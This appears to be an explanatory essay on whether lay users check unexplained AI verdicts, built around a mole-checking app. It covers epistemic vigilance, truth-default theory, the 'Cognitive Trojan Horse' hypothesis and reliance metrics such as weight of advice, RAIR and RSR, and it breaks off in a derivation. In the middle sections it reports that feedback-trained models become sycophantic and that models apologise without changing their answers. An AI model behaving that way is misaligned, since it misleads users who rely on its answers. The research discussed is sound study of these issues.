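# How lay users scrutinise unexplained AI outputs, and how stakes and explanations change that scrutiny

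## What it means to check a claim you are told

People now ask AI systems many questions that they would once have taken to a doctor, a reference book or a friend, and the systems often answer without giving reasons. Psychologists, philosophers and researchers on human–computer interaction study whether people test these answers before acting on them, and what leads them to test more or less. Suppose a woman photographs a mole on her forearm with a phone app, which classifies the picture and shows a single word, "harmless".

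She is a lay user, meaning a person with no professional training in the subject of the verdict or in how the AI system works. The word on her screen is an unexplained verdict, an AI output that states a conclusion or recommendation without giving reasons, evidence or sources. A line about the mole's even border and single colour would have counted as a reason, whether or not it was a good one. She has had plenty of practice at handling claims she is told, since most of what anyone knows came from other people. Research on how people handle such claims is older than the app and provides most of the useful concepts.

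### Checks on the source and checks on the content

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) proposes that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for checking both the source and the content of communicated information before accepting it. Its argument is evolutionary. Listeners want true and relevant information, but speakers want to produce some effect in their listeners, and may do best by saying whatever produces it, true or false. If listeners had no defence, they would stop benefiting from listening. Since people communicate constantly, they must calibrate their trust tolerably well. The paper surveys work from philosophy, linguistics and psychology, reports no experiment of its own, and calls several of its assumptions "rather speculative".

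Checking a source means judging whether the informant is competent and honest, that is, whether they have real information and intend to share it. Both can change with the topic and the occasion. You might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Such fine adjustments take effort, so people often rely on general impressions. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which participants saw a face for a tenth of a second and judged how trustworthy the person was. Their judgements correlated at 0.73 with those of other viewers who had no time limit.

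Psychologists have studied the competence check more than the honesty check, but the honesty check has a mathematical form. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, set out a model by Oktar and colleagues in which a speaker weighs what the listener's action $a$ would bring to each of them:

$$R_\text{joint}(a) = \lambda R_\text{listener}(a) + (1-\lambda) R_\text{speaker}(a)$$

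Here $\lambda$ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 (purely selfish) to 1 (purely altruistic). The speaker tends to pick words that would lead a naive listener to actions with a high joint reward. A vigilant listener infers the facts from the words, using her beliefs about $\lambda$ and the speaker's incentives. If a salesman has a $\lambda$ of 0 and earns the same commission on good and bad stock, she learns nothing about the stock from his praise.

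In the mole example, the competence question is how often the app correctly classifies moles on skin like hers from phone pictures. The honesty question is about the company that sells the app, which may profit from reassuring her or from alarming her into a paid consultation. Habits people developed for judging human speakers may not serve them well with software.

Checking the content of a claim means judging whether it is believable whoever makes it. In extreme cases this requires no context, since a valid proof is acceptable even from a liar, and nobody can truthfully say aloud "I am mute". Usually, though, the listener compares the claim with what she already believes. Sperber and colleagues argue that this takes her little extra effort, because she has to recall the relevant beliefs anyway to understand the claim, and she notices contradictions in the process. Suppose you think Gil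 is a doctor and know that medical training takes years. If Lucy then tells you he is 22, you have to either trust Lucy less or reconsider your belief about Gil.

The user with the mole can also check the app's answer against what she already believes. "Harmless" may conflict with her memory that the mole was smaller last summer, and then she has to doubt either the app or her memory. But a lay user has few beliefs about moles, so the answer usually won't conflict with any of them.

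### What arguments are for, and what their absence leaves

A speaker can try to convince a vigilant listener by giving an argument. In an example that Sperber and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Paul Grice, Andy remarks that Steve doesn't seem to have a girlfriend these days. Barbara thinks he does, but she expects Andy to disagree if she simply says so, so she says that Steve has been visiting New York a lot lately. Andy may have noticed the visits himself or may take her word for them, but either way he can see that they suggest Steve has a girlfriend. He can accept that conclusion on the basis of the visits, without having to trust Barbara about it.

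Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's general theory is that people reason mainly to produce arguments that convince others and to judge the arguments others give them. Mercier's *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology* accordingly puts giving and weighing justifications at the centre of how ordinary people think about knowledge. The theory has some support from the familiar tendency of people who reason alone to find mostly reasons for what they already think. This would be odd if reasoning were a tool for private discovery, but it is much less odd if reasoning is a tool for persuasion. The tendency does less harm in a group, because each member looks for reasons for her own side and finds flaws in everyone else's.

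All of this requires a stated argument. Levy (2022), in *In Trust We Trust*, borrows Fleisher's distinction between claims an author argues for, which readers can judge by the arguments, and claims the author only asserts, which readers have to accept on the author's word. Scholarly papers contain both. The app's "harmless" is an assertion without an argument. The user can still ask whether the source is good and whether the conclusion is plausible, but she has no premises to accept or reject and no reasoning to check for errors.

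*Beware of vested interests* (Gierth and Bromme, 2020) reports an experiment on chocolate milk in which German-speaking participants saw a table of study results and a tweet that always misinterpreted it. Such tables are easy to misread. In the paper's example, 98 patients recovered on drug A and 49 did not, while 63 recovered on drug B and 21 did not. Drug B had the higher recovery rate, three quarters compared with two thirds, but readers tend to notice the 98 recoveries on drug A. In earlier studies, only about 30 to 40% of people read such tables correctly, which is worse than guessing.

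Gierth and Bromme varied who had written the tweet (a university scientist, a spokesman for public health insurance or a lobbyist for a chocolate-milk producer) and which side he took. Participants read the table better when the lobbyist argued for his own product than when he argued against it. The side made no such difference for the scientist or the insurance spokesman, although the spokesman also had an interest in the outcome. This limited result fits the idea that suspicion of a source can lead people to look harder at the evidence. The mole app's user may be just as suspicious, but she has no table to look at, so she can only accept the word, reject it or look for evidence elsewhere.

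Her check of the source is also weaker than it seems. She will probably rely on the app's reputation, and Sperber and colleagues warn that people often accept and pass on reputations only because they are already widespread. Even a thousand five-star reviews are very little evidence of accuracy if the reviewers never learned whether their own moles were harmless.

### Trust, reliance, scrutiny and deference

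Everyday talk of "trusting AI" runs several things together, and small changes to the case pull them apart.

The user can rely on the app without trusting it. Suppose she thinks it is a toy, but the nearest dermatologist has a four-month waiting list, so she goes by the app's verdict and leaves the mole alone. Trust is an attitude, a willingness to depend on a source despite uncertainty. Researchers usually measure it by questionnaire; Gierth and Bromme, for instance, had people rate a source on seven-point scales such as incompetent to competent. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on advice, whatever one feels about its source. Levy gives the example of a climber who puts her weight on a frayed rope because her other options are worse. To tell trust from reliance, he would ask how she'd feel if the rope failed, because people feel betrayed by those they trusted but only disappointed when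 something they merely relied on lets them down.

A user who thinks highly of the app may still book a doctor's appointment. Doing so is scrutiny, which means any act of testing an output before accepting it, such as working the problem out oneself, asking for reasons or looking elsewhere. Levy would object to calling her attitude trust, because he regards "trust but verify" as a contradiction. If you ask a friend to mind your children and then install cameras, she can fairly complain that you don't trust her. Sperber and colleagues see no conflict, since for them the opposite of vigilance is *blind* trust. The disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. Levy means a bond between people, which open checking can damage. Willingness to depend on an app comes in degrees, and a user can rate hers six out of seven and still want a second opinion on something that might be cancer. Levy himself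 remarks that people grow more vigilant as more is at stake.

In a further variant, she finds labelled photographs of harmless moles and melanomas on a website, compares them with her own mole and agrees with the app. She reaches the same conclusion as if she had believed the app at once, but believing it at once would have been deference. Deference is accepting a claim because of who or what said it, rather than because one has judged the reasons for it. Comparing photographs makes her less deferential about her mole, but she still relies on someone else for the labels. The comparison also doesn't guarantee a better answer, since she may be bad at comparing moles.

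The woman who thinks the app is a toy and the woman who compared photographs both leave the mole alone, so a researcher who recorded only that outcome would count them as the same. Questionnaires about general trust have the opposite problem, because they record attitudes but not behaviour. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* reports no evidence of a link between how trusting people are in general and how they judge the truth of statements. It also describes earlier replication work in which more trusting people were readier to believe others but no better at detecting lies. Neither result lets us infer from a person's general trustfulness whether she checked a particular claim, or checked it well.

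### Belief first, or screening from the start?

Psychologists disagree about how people first respond when they read a word like "harmless". Some think people believe what they are told and doubt it afterwards, if at all. Others think people do some screening from the beginning.

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert contrasted two theories of belief, one from Descartes and one from Spinoza, which *Spinozan Doxasticism About Delusions* (Bongiorno, 2021) explains. On the Cartesian theory, a person first entertains a statement and then accepts or rejects it, and both accepting and rejecting take effort. On the Spinozan theory, a person automatically believes any statement they entertain, and only rejecting it afterwards takes effort. The theories therefore make different predictions about distracted people. Distraction should hamper both acceptance and rejection if Descartes was right, but only rejection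 if Spinoza was right, leaving people believing things they would otherwise have rejected.

Gilbert and his colleagues tested this in 1990 with invented definitions of Hopi words, such as "a twyrin is a doctor". Shortly after each one, participants saw whether it was true or false. On some trials, they also had to respond to a tone at that moment. The interruption made them worse at remembering that false statements were false but did not impair their memory that true statements were true, as the Spinozan theory predicts.

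Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, reached a related position by studying lying. In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, he argues that people believe others unless something triggers suspicion, and that until then it doesn't occur to them that perhaps they shouldn't. In his first experiment, he tried to make participants suspicious, but even the most suspicious group leaned towards belief. He first put this down to lazy thinking, but later came to see it as useful, because most people are honest most of the time and conversation could not work without this default. The default also makes lies harder to catch. According to *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, which applies Levine's theory to political fact-checking, people tell lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, and they identify lies less than half the time.

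Sperber and colleagues first question Gilbert's evidence. Learning that "a Monishna is a star" is false has no consequences for anyone, so participants had no reason to spend effort on it. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran an otherwise similar experiment in 2005 with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", automatic acceptance disappeared. Sperber and colleagues also argue that if people examine claims only when circumstances call for it, they need some way to notice those circumstances, and noticing them is already a form of vigilance. They compare it to walking down a crowded street, where pedestrians can trust one another not to collide because each of them pays some attention to the others, mostly without being aware of it.

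They concede to the other side that a listener can understand a speaker only if she interprets the words as if she were going to accept them, and that this provisional trust may make her more likely to really accept them.

Later evidence weakens the strong Spinozan claim but does not settle the matter. Bongiorno notes that Nadarevic and Erdfelder ran experiments like Gilbert's in 2019 and got very different results. *More than true or false* had participants make judgements about colour while varying the truth of the claims they saw. When the claims were neutral or went against their beliefs, participants took longer to answer "yes" with false claims than with true ones, which suggests that they were registering truth without being asked to. When the claims matched their beliefs, truth made no difference to how quickly they answered "yes". The statistical interaction behind that contrast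 was significant only in a one-tailed test, so the contrast is weak evidence.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* cites a meta-analysis of more than 190,000 participants, who rejected true information more often than they accepted false information. The apparent conflict with Levine may arise because researchers have to ask people whether a claim is true in order to count such errors, and the question gives people a reason to doubt the claim.

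Levy's account suggests that Levine and Sperber disagree less than they seem to. He distinguishes implicit vigilance, which runs in the background and leaves trust intact, from explicit vigilance, which is deliberate and starts when implicit vigilance detects a possible problem. Something has to detect Levine's triggers, and implicit vigilance would do that. Gilbert's strong claim, that understanding a sentence is believing it, still conflicts with Sperber's view, but the difference may matter little in the mole example. The word "harmless" matters a good deal to the person reading it, so the Hopi experiments are a poor guide to how she will respond. But a single plausible word contains little that could make her suspicious or conflict with what she knows, so under either theory we would expect that she often won't stop to check.

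### When not checking is reasonable

Levy argues that relying on claims without checking them is not, in general, a mistake. No scientist could check more than a tiny part of the work she relies on, even if she did nothing else, and she often lacks the training to check the rest. The paper reporting the Higgs boson, for example, had more than 5,000 authors. Checking would also take time away from her own research.

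He adds that deliberate suspicion works badly, because most signs of untrustworthiness are ambiguous. His example is an anthropology professor on Twitter who turned out not to exist. Afterwards, people pointed to warning signs such as stock photographs in her posts, but plenty of genuine people use those too. Someone who tried to catch every impostor by such signs would reject more honest speakers than fakes, because honest speakers are much more common.

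The same arithmetic applies to the app. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it calls 100 moles harmless and is right about 90 of them. A lay user who is fairly good at judging moles might object to 6 of the 10 wrong verdicts and 18 of the 90 right ones. If she overrules the app each time she objects, she ends up right about 78 moles, fewer than the 90 she would have got right by accepting every verdict. If she instead takes the 24 moles she doubts to a dermatologist who judges them all correctly, she ends up right about 96, but needs 24 appointments. Whether checking helps depends on how good the check is and what she does with the result.

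Levy defends default trust only for people in well-functioning networks, where someone catches the errors and frauds. Sperber and colleagues made a similar point about Google in 2010: people who know nothing about how it ranks pages still don't rely on it blindly, because they adopted it after seeing it work and can judge each page once they open it. The mole app does worse on both counts, because a user seldom learns whether "harmless" was correct, or learns too late, and she has no page to open and judge. Her deference is reasonable if someone competent has tested the app on moles like hers and would have made the failures known, but she usually doesn't know whether anyone has.

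## Whether habits for judging human speakers work on AI

The woman with the mole app learned to judge informants by dealing with people. She has heard doctors hesitate, salesmen gush and friends admit that they were guessing, and she uses such signs without thinking about it. Maynard's *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (2026) and Kubsch's *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science* (2026) argue that these habits go wrong when the informant is an AI system. Both papers are theoretical and report no experiments of their own. They deal mainly with large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which write by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. Their shared argument has four steps:

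1. People take fluency, confidence and an apparent lack of self-interest as signs that a speaker is reliable.
2. In human speakers these signs are informative, because they are hard to produce without knowledge or because misusing them damages a reputation.
3. A language model produces the same signs without paying either price.
4. So the signs no longer track accuracy, and people's checks let through claims that they should stop.

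Maynard calls this the Cognitive Trojan Horse hypothesis. The chatbot really is fluent and has no commission to earn. He calls such features "honest non-signals" because they are genuine but don't indicate what they would in a person.

### From human speakers to language models

Psychologists have good evidence that people treat "processing fluency", the ease with which they take in information, as a sign of truth. Maynard cites work by Fazio and colleagues from 2015, in which this happened even when participants knew facts that contradicted the statement, and work by Nadarevic and Aßfalg from 2017, in which explicit warnings did not remove the effect. On confidence, Kubsch cites a 2007 finding by Tenney and colleagues that people preferred a confident source until an error showed that its confidence was unwarranted, and only then favoured a source whose confidence matched its accuracy.

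Self-interest seems to matter too, since Gierth and Bromme's participants read a table better when a lobbyist was defending his own product. But none of this shows that people believe a chatbot's prose more than equally fluent human prose, a comparison Maynard lists among the studies still to be done.

Some signals are reliable because they are hard to fake. Mercier, whose work also supplies the main case against Maynard, gives an example from animals in Wiblin's interview *Hugo Mercier on why gullibility and misinformation are overrated*. Some gazelles jump on the spot when wild dogs are nearby. A sick or old gazelle can't do this, so the dogs can take the jumping as evidence that the animal would outrun them. Similarly, a person normally has to understand a difficult subject to talk about it fluently, and a doctor who says "that's outside my specialty" shows that she knows the limits of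 her competence. Kubsch adds that a confident speaker risks damaging his reputation if he turns out to be wrong.

This step has the least evidence. Neither paper measures how well fluency or confidence predicts accuracy in human speakers. People distinguish lies from truths at close to chance, which suggests that the signs of honesty, at least, were never very informative. If the signs were already weak in human speakers, people lose less when those signs fail on AI.

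There is much better evidence that a language model can produce fluent falsehoods without the difficulty a person would have. It is built to write fluently, so its invented facts read as smoothly as its true ones. Developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Maynard reports that Sharma and colleagues found in 2024 that this training produces sycophancy, or agreement with the user over truth, and that raters sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

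People already discount some signs that take little effort to produce, such as an advertisement's claim that a soap is the best. Maynard replies that advertising looks easy to produce, comes from someone who visibly wants a sale, and is the same for everybody, whereas a chatbot's answer looks as if it took effort, has no visible motive and addresses the user's own question. He grants that people had to learn to be suspicious of advertising, and that they might learn to judge AI as well.

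Models also vary in how sure they sound. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged the answers of 14 models with scripted objections such as "That's completely false" and classified the replies. The models referred the matter to an outside authority, such as a doctor, in 57% of replies when the original question had asked for health advice, and in 6% when it was factual. This looks like a doctor admitting the limits of her knowledge, but the study did not record whether models did it more often when they were wrong. Apologies came with an unchanged answer 59% of the time, so a user who takes an apology as a retraction, as she might with a person, would often be mistaken.

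The claim that people's checks fail on AI is still conjecture. Chatbots do make errors worth catching. Kubsch cites an audit by Draelos and colleagues (2026) in which physicians judged 5 to 13% of public chatbots' answers to patients' questions unsafe. That figure doesn't measure how many of the unsafe answers patients would have believed. Maynard writes that nobody has yet tested his hypothesis directly, and he is cautious about the nearest evidence. For example, frequent AI users scored lower on critical thinking in Gerlich's study of 666 people, but people who think less critically may use AI more.

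The hypothesis also fits some AI outputs better than others. Maynard is concerned with conversation, where a chatbot's warmth and attentiveness may lead people to judge it as they would a person. He separates this from automation bias, the long-documented tendency of operators in fields such as aviation and medicine not to check a machine's recommendations. The mole app has no warmth and hardly any prose, so the only such cues left are its flat confidence and lack of a visible motive.

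### Mercier's case against gullibility

In *How Gullible Are We?*, Mercier (2017) reviews evidence from psychology and social science and concludes that people are not strongly gullible. They compare messages with what they already believe, adjust their trust to the source's competence and goodwill, and weigh arguments. As evolutionary background, he says in the interview with Wiblin that chimpanzees generally ignore a human who points to help them find something, because chimpanzees have little reason to trust one another. Humans accept far more information from others, and can do so safely because they check it.

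The most basic check is whether a claim is plausible. In Upworthy Science's *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, Mercier says that even small children become suspicious if you tell them you are 200 years old. This check doesn't depend on how the speaker sounds, so if it works as he thinks, people will doubt an implausible claim however fluently a chatbot states it.

Mercier uses vaccination as one example of how strongly prior beliefs affect whether people can be persuaded. Some people in every society oppose it, but their reasons differ from place to place, including that it causes autism, that it makes people sterile or, in the early days of smallpox inoculation, that it would turn them into cows. Mercier infers that these stories have little influence on whether people oppose vaccination. People who already find it alarming to inject a healthy baby with something related to a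 disease adopt whichever justification is going around. The example also shows the limits of his case, because vaccination works, and people who reject it because it clashes with their prior beliefs are wrong. Checking claims against prior beliefs makes people hard to persuade, which protects them from new errors but also keeps them from accepting some truths.

Recent results on persuasion by AI seem to conflict with Mercier's view, but they provide little evidence about whether users would act on an unexplained verdict. Maynard cites a 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues of nearly 77,000 participants and 19 language models, in which, he reports, AI-written messages shifted attitudes more than human-written ones. Persuasive messages contain arguments, however, and Mercier holds that people generally do change their minds when given a good argument. He also distinguishes beliefs that guide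 people's actions from beliefs they hold, perhaps firmly, without acting on them. The study measured short-term changes in attitude, which may not lead to action.

In reply to Mercier, Kubsch accepts that people are hard to deceive in human conversation, because a human speaker's reputation and interests keep signs of trustworthiness reliable. He argues that the way AI systems are trained makes those signs unreliable. His reply concerns how people judge sources. It doesn't address how they compare a claim with their own beliefs, a comparison that Kubsch himself thinks a good evaluation should rest on.

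### A verdict she can contradict and one she cannot

Kubsch describes that comparison as an automatic check that determines how much scrutiny a claim gets. Careful checking takes effort, so a person starts it only when her doubt passes some threshold. He uses "calibrated vigilance" to mean scrutiny in proportion to how unreliable a claim is likely to be, given the evidence the person has. By this standard, she is calibrated if she accepts a false claim that she has no reason to doubt, but not if she accepts a true claim because it sounded confident.

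If the woman draws a dot of ink on her arm, tries the app on it, and it shows "melanoma", Mercier and Kubsch would both expect her to reject the verdict, because it contradicts something she has firmly in mind. Maynard lists robust prior knowledge among the conditions that may protect people. Even the philosophical paper *Belief*, which describes humans as remarkably gullible, grants that they can reject implausible information.

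Disagreement begins when she is less sure of what she knows. Suppose the app calls a real mole harmless, but she half remembers that it has grown and has read that growth is a warning sign. Kubsch thinks a confident statement can override a doubt like hers, and the finding by Fazio and colleagues gives him some support. Mercier's account implies that her doubt should be harder to override, because the app has given her no argument against it.

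A polished error can also be one that the user's existing ideas don't expose. Kubsch's example is a student who asks an AI why a dropped ball bounces a little lower each time. If the AI answers that each bounce uses up energy, a student who knows that energy is conserved will reject this at once. If it instead attributes the loss to the work that gravity does on the ball as it rises, the answer sounds expert, and everyday ideas about energy neither support nor contradict it. To find the error, the student has to work out that the ball regains on the way down all the kinetic energy that it lost to gravity on the way up. The energy is lost as heat and sound when the ball deforms against the floor.

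The woman with the mole usually has less information for judging the answer than the student does, and "harmless" is a plausible answer about a mole. Mercier says that when a claim is plausible, whether people accept it depends mainly on its source. So in this case his confidence in human judgement depends on how well she judges the source, and Maynard and Kubsch think that this is the judgement that goes wrong.

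Mercier uses "sources" to mean things like a reliable newspaper or a colleague who knows the field. Kubsch thinks chatbot users have little of that kind to go on, so they imagine an author based on the answer's tone and their own idea of how an expert sounds. The same technical language may lead one reader to defer and another, whose community has been harmed by science, to reject the claim, though neither has examined the claim itself. Kubsch recommends leaving the question open or taking it to someone who can check.

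Experience with a source might help people judge it. Harkness (2020), reviewing Mercier's book *Not Born Yesterday*, cites experiments by Toshio Yamagishi in which the most trusting participants were also the best at telling whom to trust. She attributes this to people learning to judge trustworthiness by trusting others and sometimes discovering that they were wrong. This is hard to reconcile with the replication work that found trusting people no better at detecting lies. Such learning would also be of little help to the app's user, who may go years without discovering that their trust was misplaced.

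### Treating AI as an authority

A user who can't judge a claim may still treat its source as an authority. Philosophers usually define an epistemic authority as someone who can inform others because she knows more, or is more able, in some field. They disagree about whether the authority's verdict should replace the listener's own reasons (the "preemption" view) or be weighed together with them (the "total evidence" view). Lange argues in *Epistemic Deference to AI* that the familiar objections to preemption, such as uncritical deference, apply with more force to AI systems because their workings are opaque.

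A small calculation shows what is at stake between the two views. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the app calls 90% of harmless moles harmless, but also 10% of melanomas. If $p$ was the chance of melanoma before she used the app, the chance after it shows "harmless" is

$$\frac{0.1\,p}{0.1\,p + 0.9\,(1-p)}$$

If 1 in 100 moles of this kind is a melanoma, the app's verdict brings the chance down to about 0.1%. But if she remembers that hers has grown, and 1 in 10 growing moles is a melanoma, the chance after the verdict is still about 1.2%, more than ten times as high. The app could not have taken the growth into account, because a single photograph can't show it, so she loses that information if she lets the verdict replace her own reasons.

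Some people seem to give AI this kind of authority. According to Alnasser and colleagues, Kapania and colleagues found in 2022 that users in India often took AI judgements to be correct and safe regardless of the stakes. The finding is dated, because few people had then used a chatbot built on a language model, and it concerns how these users regarded AI, which may differ from how they acted on it. It seems to conflict with Maynard's expectation that people check more deliberately when they know a decision is consequential. It also doesn't describe everyone. In 2025, Yang and Ma identified five kinds of relationship that people form with AI as a source of knowledge, and these varied with the task, the field and the user's expertise.

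People may defer in this way because they believe that machines have no feelings or interests to bias them and so are more objective than humans. Sundar and Kim call this belief the "machine heuristic". It would make AI seem disinterested, as Maynard's argument requires, but people don't apply it in every case. When about a thousand adults in Germany read the same advice on sunscreen from either a chatbot or a scientist, they rated the scientist as more objective and more trustworthy. Participants who thought their source was objective also tended to trust it, whether it was the chatbot or the scientist. So people do seem to treat objectivity as a sign of reliability, but they don't automatically assume that a machine is objective.

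None of this settles whether AI deserves to count as an authority. Rico Hauswald argued in 2025 that it can, and Bell (2026) summarises his argument in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*. On the usual definition, an authority has beliefs and testifies to them, and current AI probably does neither. Hauswald points out that people also defer to other things that lack beliefs. He proposes that an authority is anything that indicates a claim's truth strongly enough that one should adopt the attitude it suggests. Bell objects that this definition would make a tree's rings an authority on the tree's age, which reduces authority to reliability.

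Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that AI can't be an epistemic authority because it can't take responsibility or be held to account. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, deny that AI systems can have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions. The mole app's user could accept both arguments and still have good reason to rely on the app's result if the app has been well tested.

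Bell would rather leave the definition alone and reason about AI as if it were a human informant, wherever the differences don't matter to the question. Suppose two mole-checking apps disagree. If they were human experts, a layperson would look at their track records, their interests and whether other experts agree with them, and she can check much the same things about the apps. So some habits for judging human speakers, such as looking up a track record, carry over to AI, though others, such as listening for a hesitant voice, only work on people.

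### What the two sides predict

Both sides expect a user to reject an unexplained verdict that plainly contradicts what she knows. If she knows nothing about the subject, both should expect her to accept the app's wrong verdicts about as often as its right ones, because the word "harmless" doesn't help her tell them apart. An experiment in which lay users fail to catch such errors would therefore not show that Maynard is right.

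A more telling test would vary the wording and the app's known record separately. If Maynard and Kubsch are right, confident wording should make people more willing to accept a verdict even when the verdict is no more accurate. If Mercier is right, people should respond mainly to what they know about the app's record and its maker's interests, and the wording should matter little once they know these.

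Kubsch expects that a user with some relevant knowledge will sometimes accept errors the app states confidently, even though she knows enough to reject them. Mercier's account suggests that she will stay close to her original opinion if the app gives no argument. When users lack the knowledge to judge an answer, Kubsch expects calibrated users to suspend judgement or look elsewhere, and the rest to rely on their impression of the source. He warns that researchers can't test this by asking people to evaluate a claim, because the request makes them check it.

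The two critics differ over who is most at risk. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable, since they may be too sure they would notice an error and are better at justifying what they have come to believe. Kubsch expects better-prepared people to check more.

Maynard and Mercier would also expect different results if the app gave reasons. If Maynard is right, users would be more likely to accept a warm, fluent paragraph than the single word "harmless", even if both are wrong. On Mercier's view, the paragraph would make users more likely to accept the answer mainly when its reasons are good, because a bad reason gives them something to object to.

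## How experiments measure trust, reliance and scrutiny

Researchers can tell whether confident wording, a good track record or a stated reason changes what people do with an AI's verdict only if they know what those people would have done without the verdict. A woman who leaves her mole alone after an app labels it "harmless" may have believed the app, or she may have been going to leave it alone anyway. Most experiments therefore ask participants for their own opinion before showing them the AI's.

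### A first answer, advice and a final answer

The usual procedure comes from research on human advisers, in which psychologists call the person who decides the "judge" and the source of the advice the "advisor". In a judge-advisor experiment, participants answer a question alone, see the advice and then answer again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, used this design to study how people tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones with an AI system's help. Each trial had three steps:

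1. The participant read a review, called it genuine or fake, and rated their confidence from 1 to 7.
2. The screen showed the AI's prediction. Half the participants saw only the prediction, and the other half also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.
3. The participant kept or changed the answer and rated their confidence again.

Participants judged whether each of 16 reviews was genuine or fake, and earned 12 cents for each correct answer on top of a base payment. The researchers knew the right answers because paid online workers had written the fake reviews. They chose eight reviews that the AI had classified correctly and eight that it had classified incorrectly, although its usual accuracy was 86%.

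In a concurrent design, participants see the advice with the question and answer only once. This is closer to how people use the mole app, but it doesn't show whether the advice changed a particular person's mind. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on AI advice and found that 20 asked participants for an initial answer before showing them the advice, while four used a concurrent design for at least part of the experiment. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so this literature is mostly about lay users. The review included only experiments that took account of whether the advice was right, which leaves out many that recorded only trust or agreement.

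### How far advice moves a number

When the answers are numbers, researchers can calculate how far a person moved towards the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) gives the standard formula for this "weight of advice":

$$\text{WoA} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

Suppose the app shows a probability of melanoma instead of a word. The woman first guesses 30%, the app shows 10%, and she settles on 25%. She has moved 5 of the 20 points towards the app, so her weight of advice is 0.25. A weight of 0 means that she ignored the app, and a weight of 1 means that she adopted its figure. If her first guess had been 10% too, the formula would divide by zero, and researchers would have to drop the case. (Raees and Papangelis print the fraction upside down in their appendix, which would give her a weight of 4.)

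*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people revised their estimates after advice but stayed too close to their own first answers. People also find it hard to ignore advice completely. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023) reports that in earlier experiments, advice shifted final estimates by almost 50% when people considered it perfect, about 30% when average, and about 10% when bad.

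Very different behaviour can produce the same average weight. If half the participants adopt the advice and half ignore it, the average is 0.5, the same as if everyone had moved halfway towards the advice. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* therefore separates how often people changed their answers from how far they moved when they did. Participants changed their answers more often for AI advice than for human advice on art, cities and census data, but less often on sarcasm.

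The formula also leaves out the truth. If the mole is a melanoma, the woman would have done better to stay at 30%.

### Correcting errors and keeping right answers

When the task is a choice, such as genuine or fake, people who disagree with the AI either switch to its answer or don't. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes two measures for such choices. The agreement fraction is the share of all final answers that match the AI's, including answers people would have given anyway. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure depends on whether the AI was right.

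Schemmer and colleagues proposed two ratios that do. Relative AI reliance, or RAIR, covers cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right. Relative self-reliance, or RSR, covers cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong:

$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers that met right advice}}$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept after wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers that met wrong advice}}$$

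Relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR) would both be 100% for someone who always followed right advice and always resisted wrong advice. Participants who saw only the AI's prediction had a RAIR of 30% and an RSR of 72%. This means they switched to right advice in 30% of the cases where their first answer was wrong, and to wrong advice in 28% of the cases where their first answer was right. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but participants mostly kept their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong.

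Both ratios leave out cases in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If the woman already thought her mole was harmless and the app agreed, her final answer doesn't show whether she relied on the app or on her own judgement. Raees and Papangelis describe an older method that would count this as overreliance if the mole were a melanoma, because her final answer would match wrong advice. Schemmer and colleagues exclude it because she would have made the same mistake without the app. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer's. The other two used a scheme that also classifies cases of agreement and distinguishes helpful from harmful influence by the AI.

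### When following more looks like judging better

An invented example shows how the two ratios can mislead. Two groups answer yes-or-no questions, and each group disagrees with the AI 60 times. Exactly one side is right in each disagreement, so in each group the AI is right 40 times and the participants are right 20 times.

Group A corrects 24 of its 40 wrong answers and keeps 8 of its 20 right ones, which gives a RAIR of 0.60 and an RSR of 0.40. Group B corrects 32 of 40 and keeps 4 of 20, which gives 0.80 and 0.20. Neither group distinguishes good advice from bad. Group A switches to the AI's answer 60% of the time whether the AI is right or wrong, and Group B does so 80% of the time. The ratios differ because Group B switches more often, and both groups could have got the same ratios by switching at random.

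Even so, Group B ends up with more right answers. If we swap the 40 and the 20, so that the AI is wrong in most of the disagreements, and let both groups switch as often as before, Group A comes out ahead:

| | Right answers when the AI is right in 40 of 60 | Right answers when the AI is right in 20 of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (switches 60% of the time) | 24 + 8 = 32 | 12 + 16 = 28 |
| Group B (switches 80% of the time) | 32 + 4 = 36 | 16 + 8 = 24 |

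Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, prove the general rule. Let $p$ be the share of advice that is right and $a$ the share that people follow. If they can't tell right advice from wrong, their expected accuracy is

$$ap + (1-a)(1-p) = (1-p) + (2p-1)\,a$$

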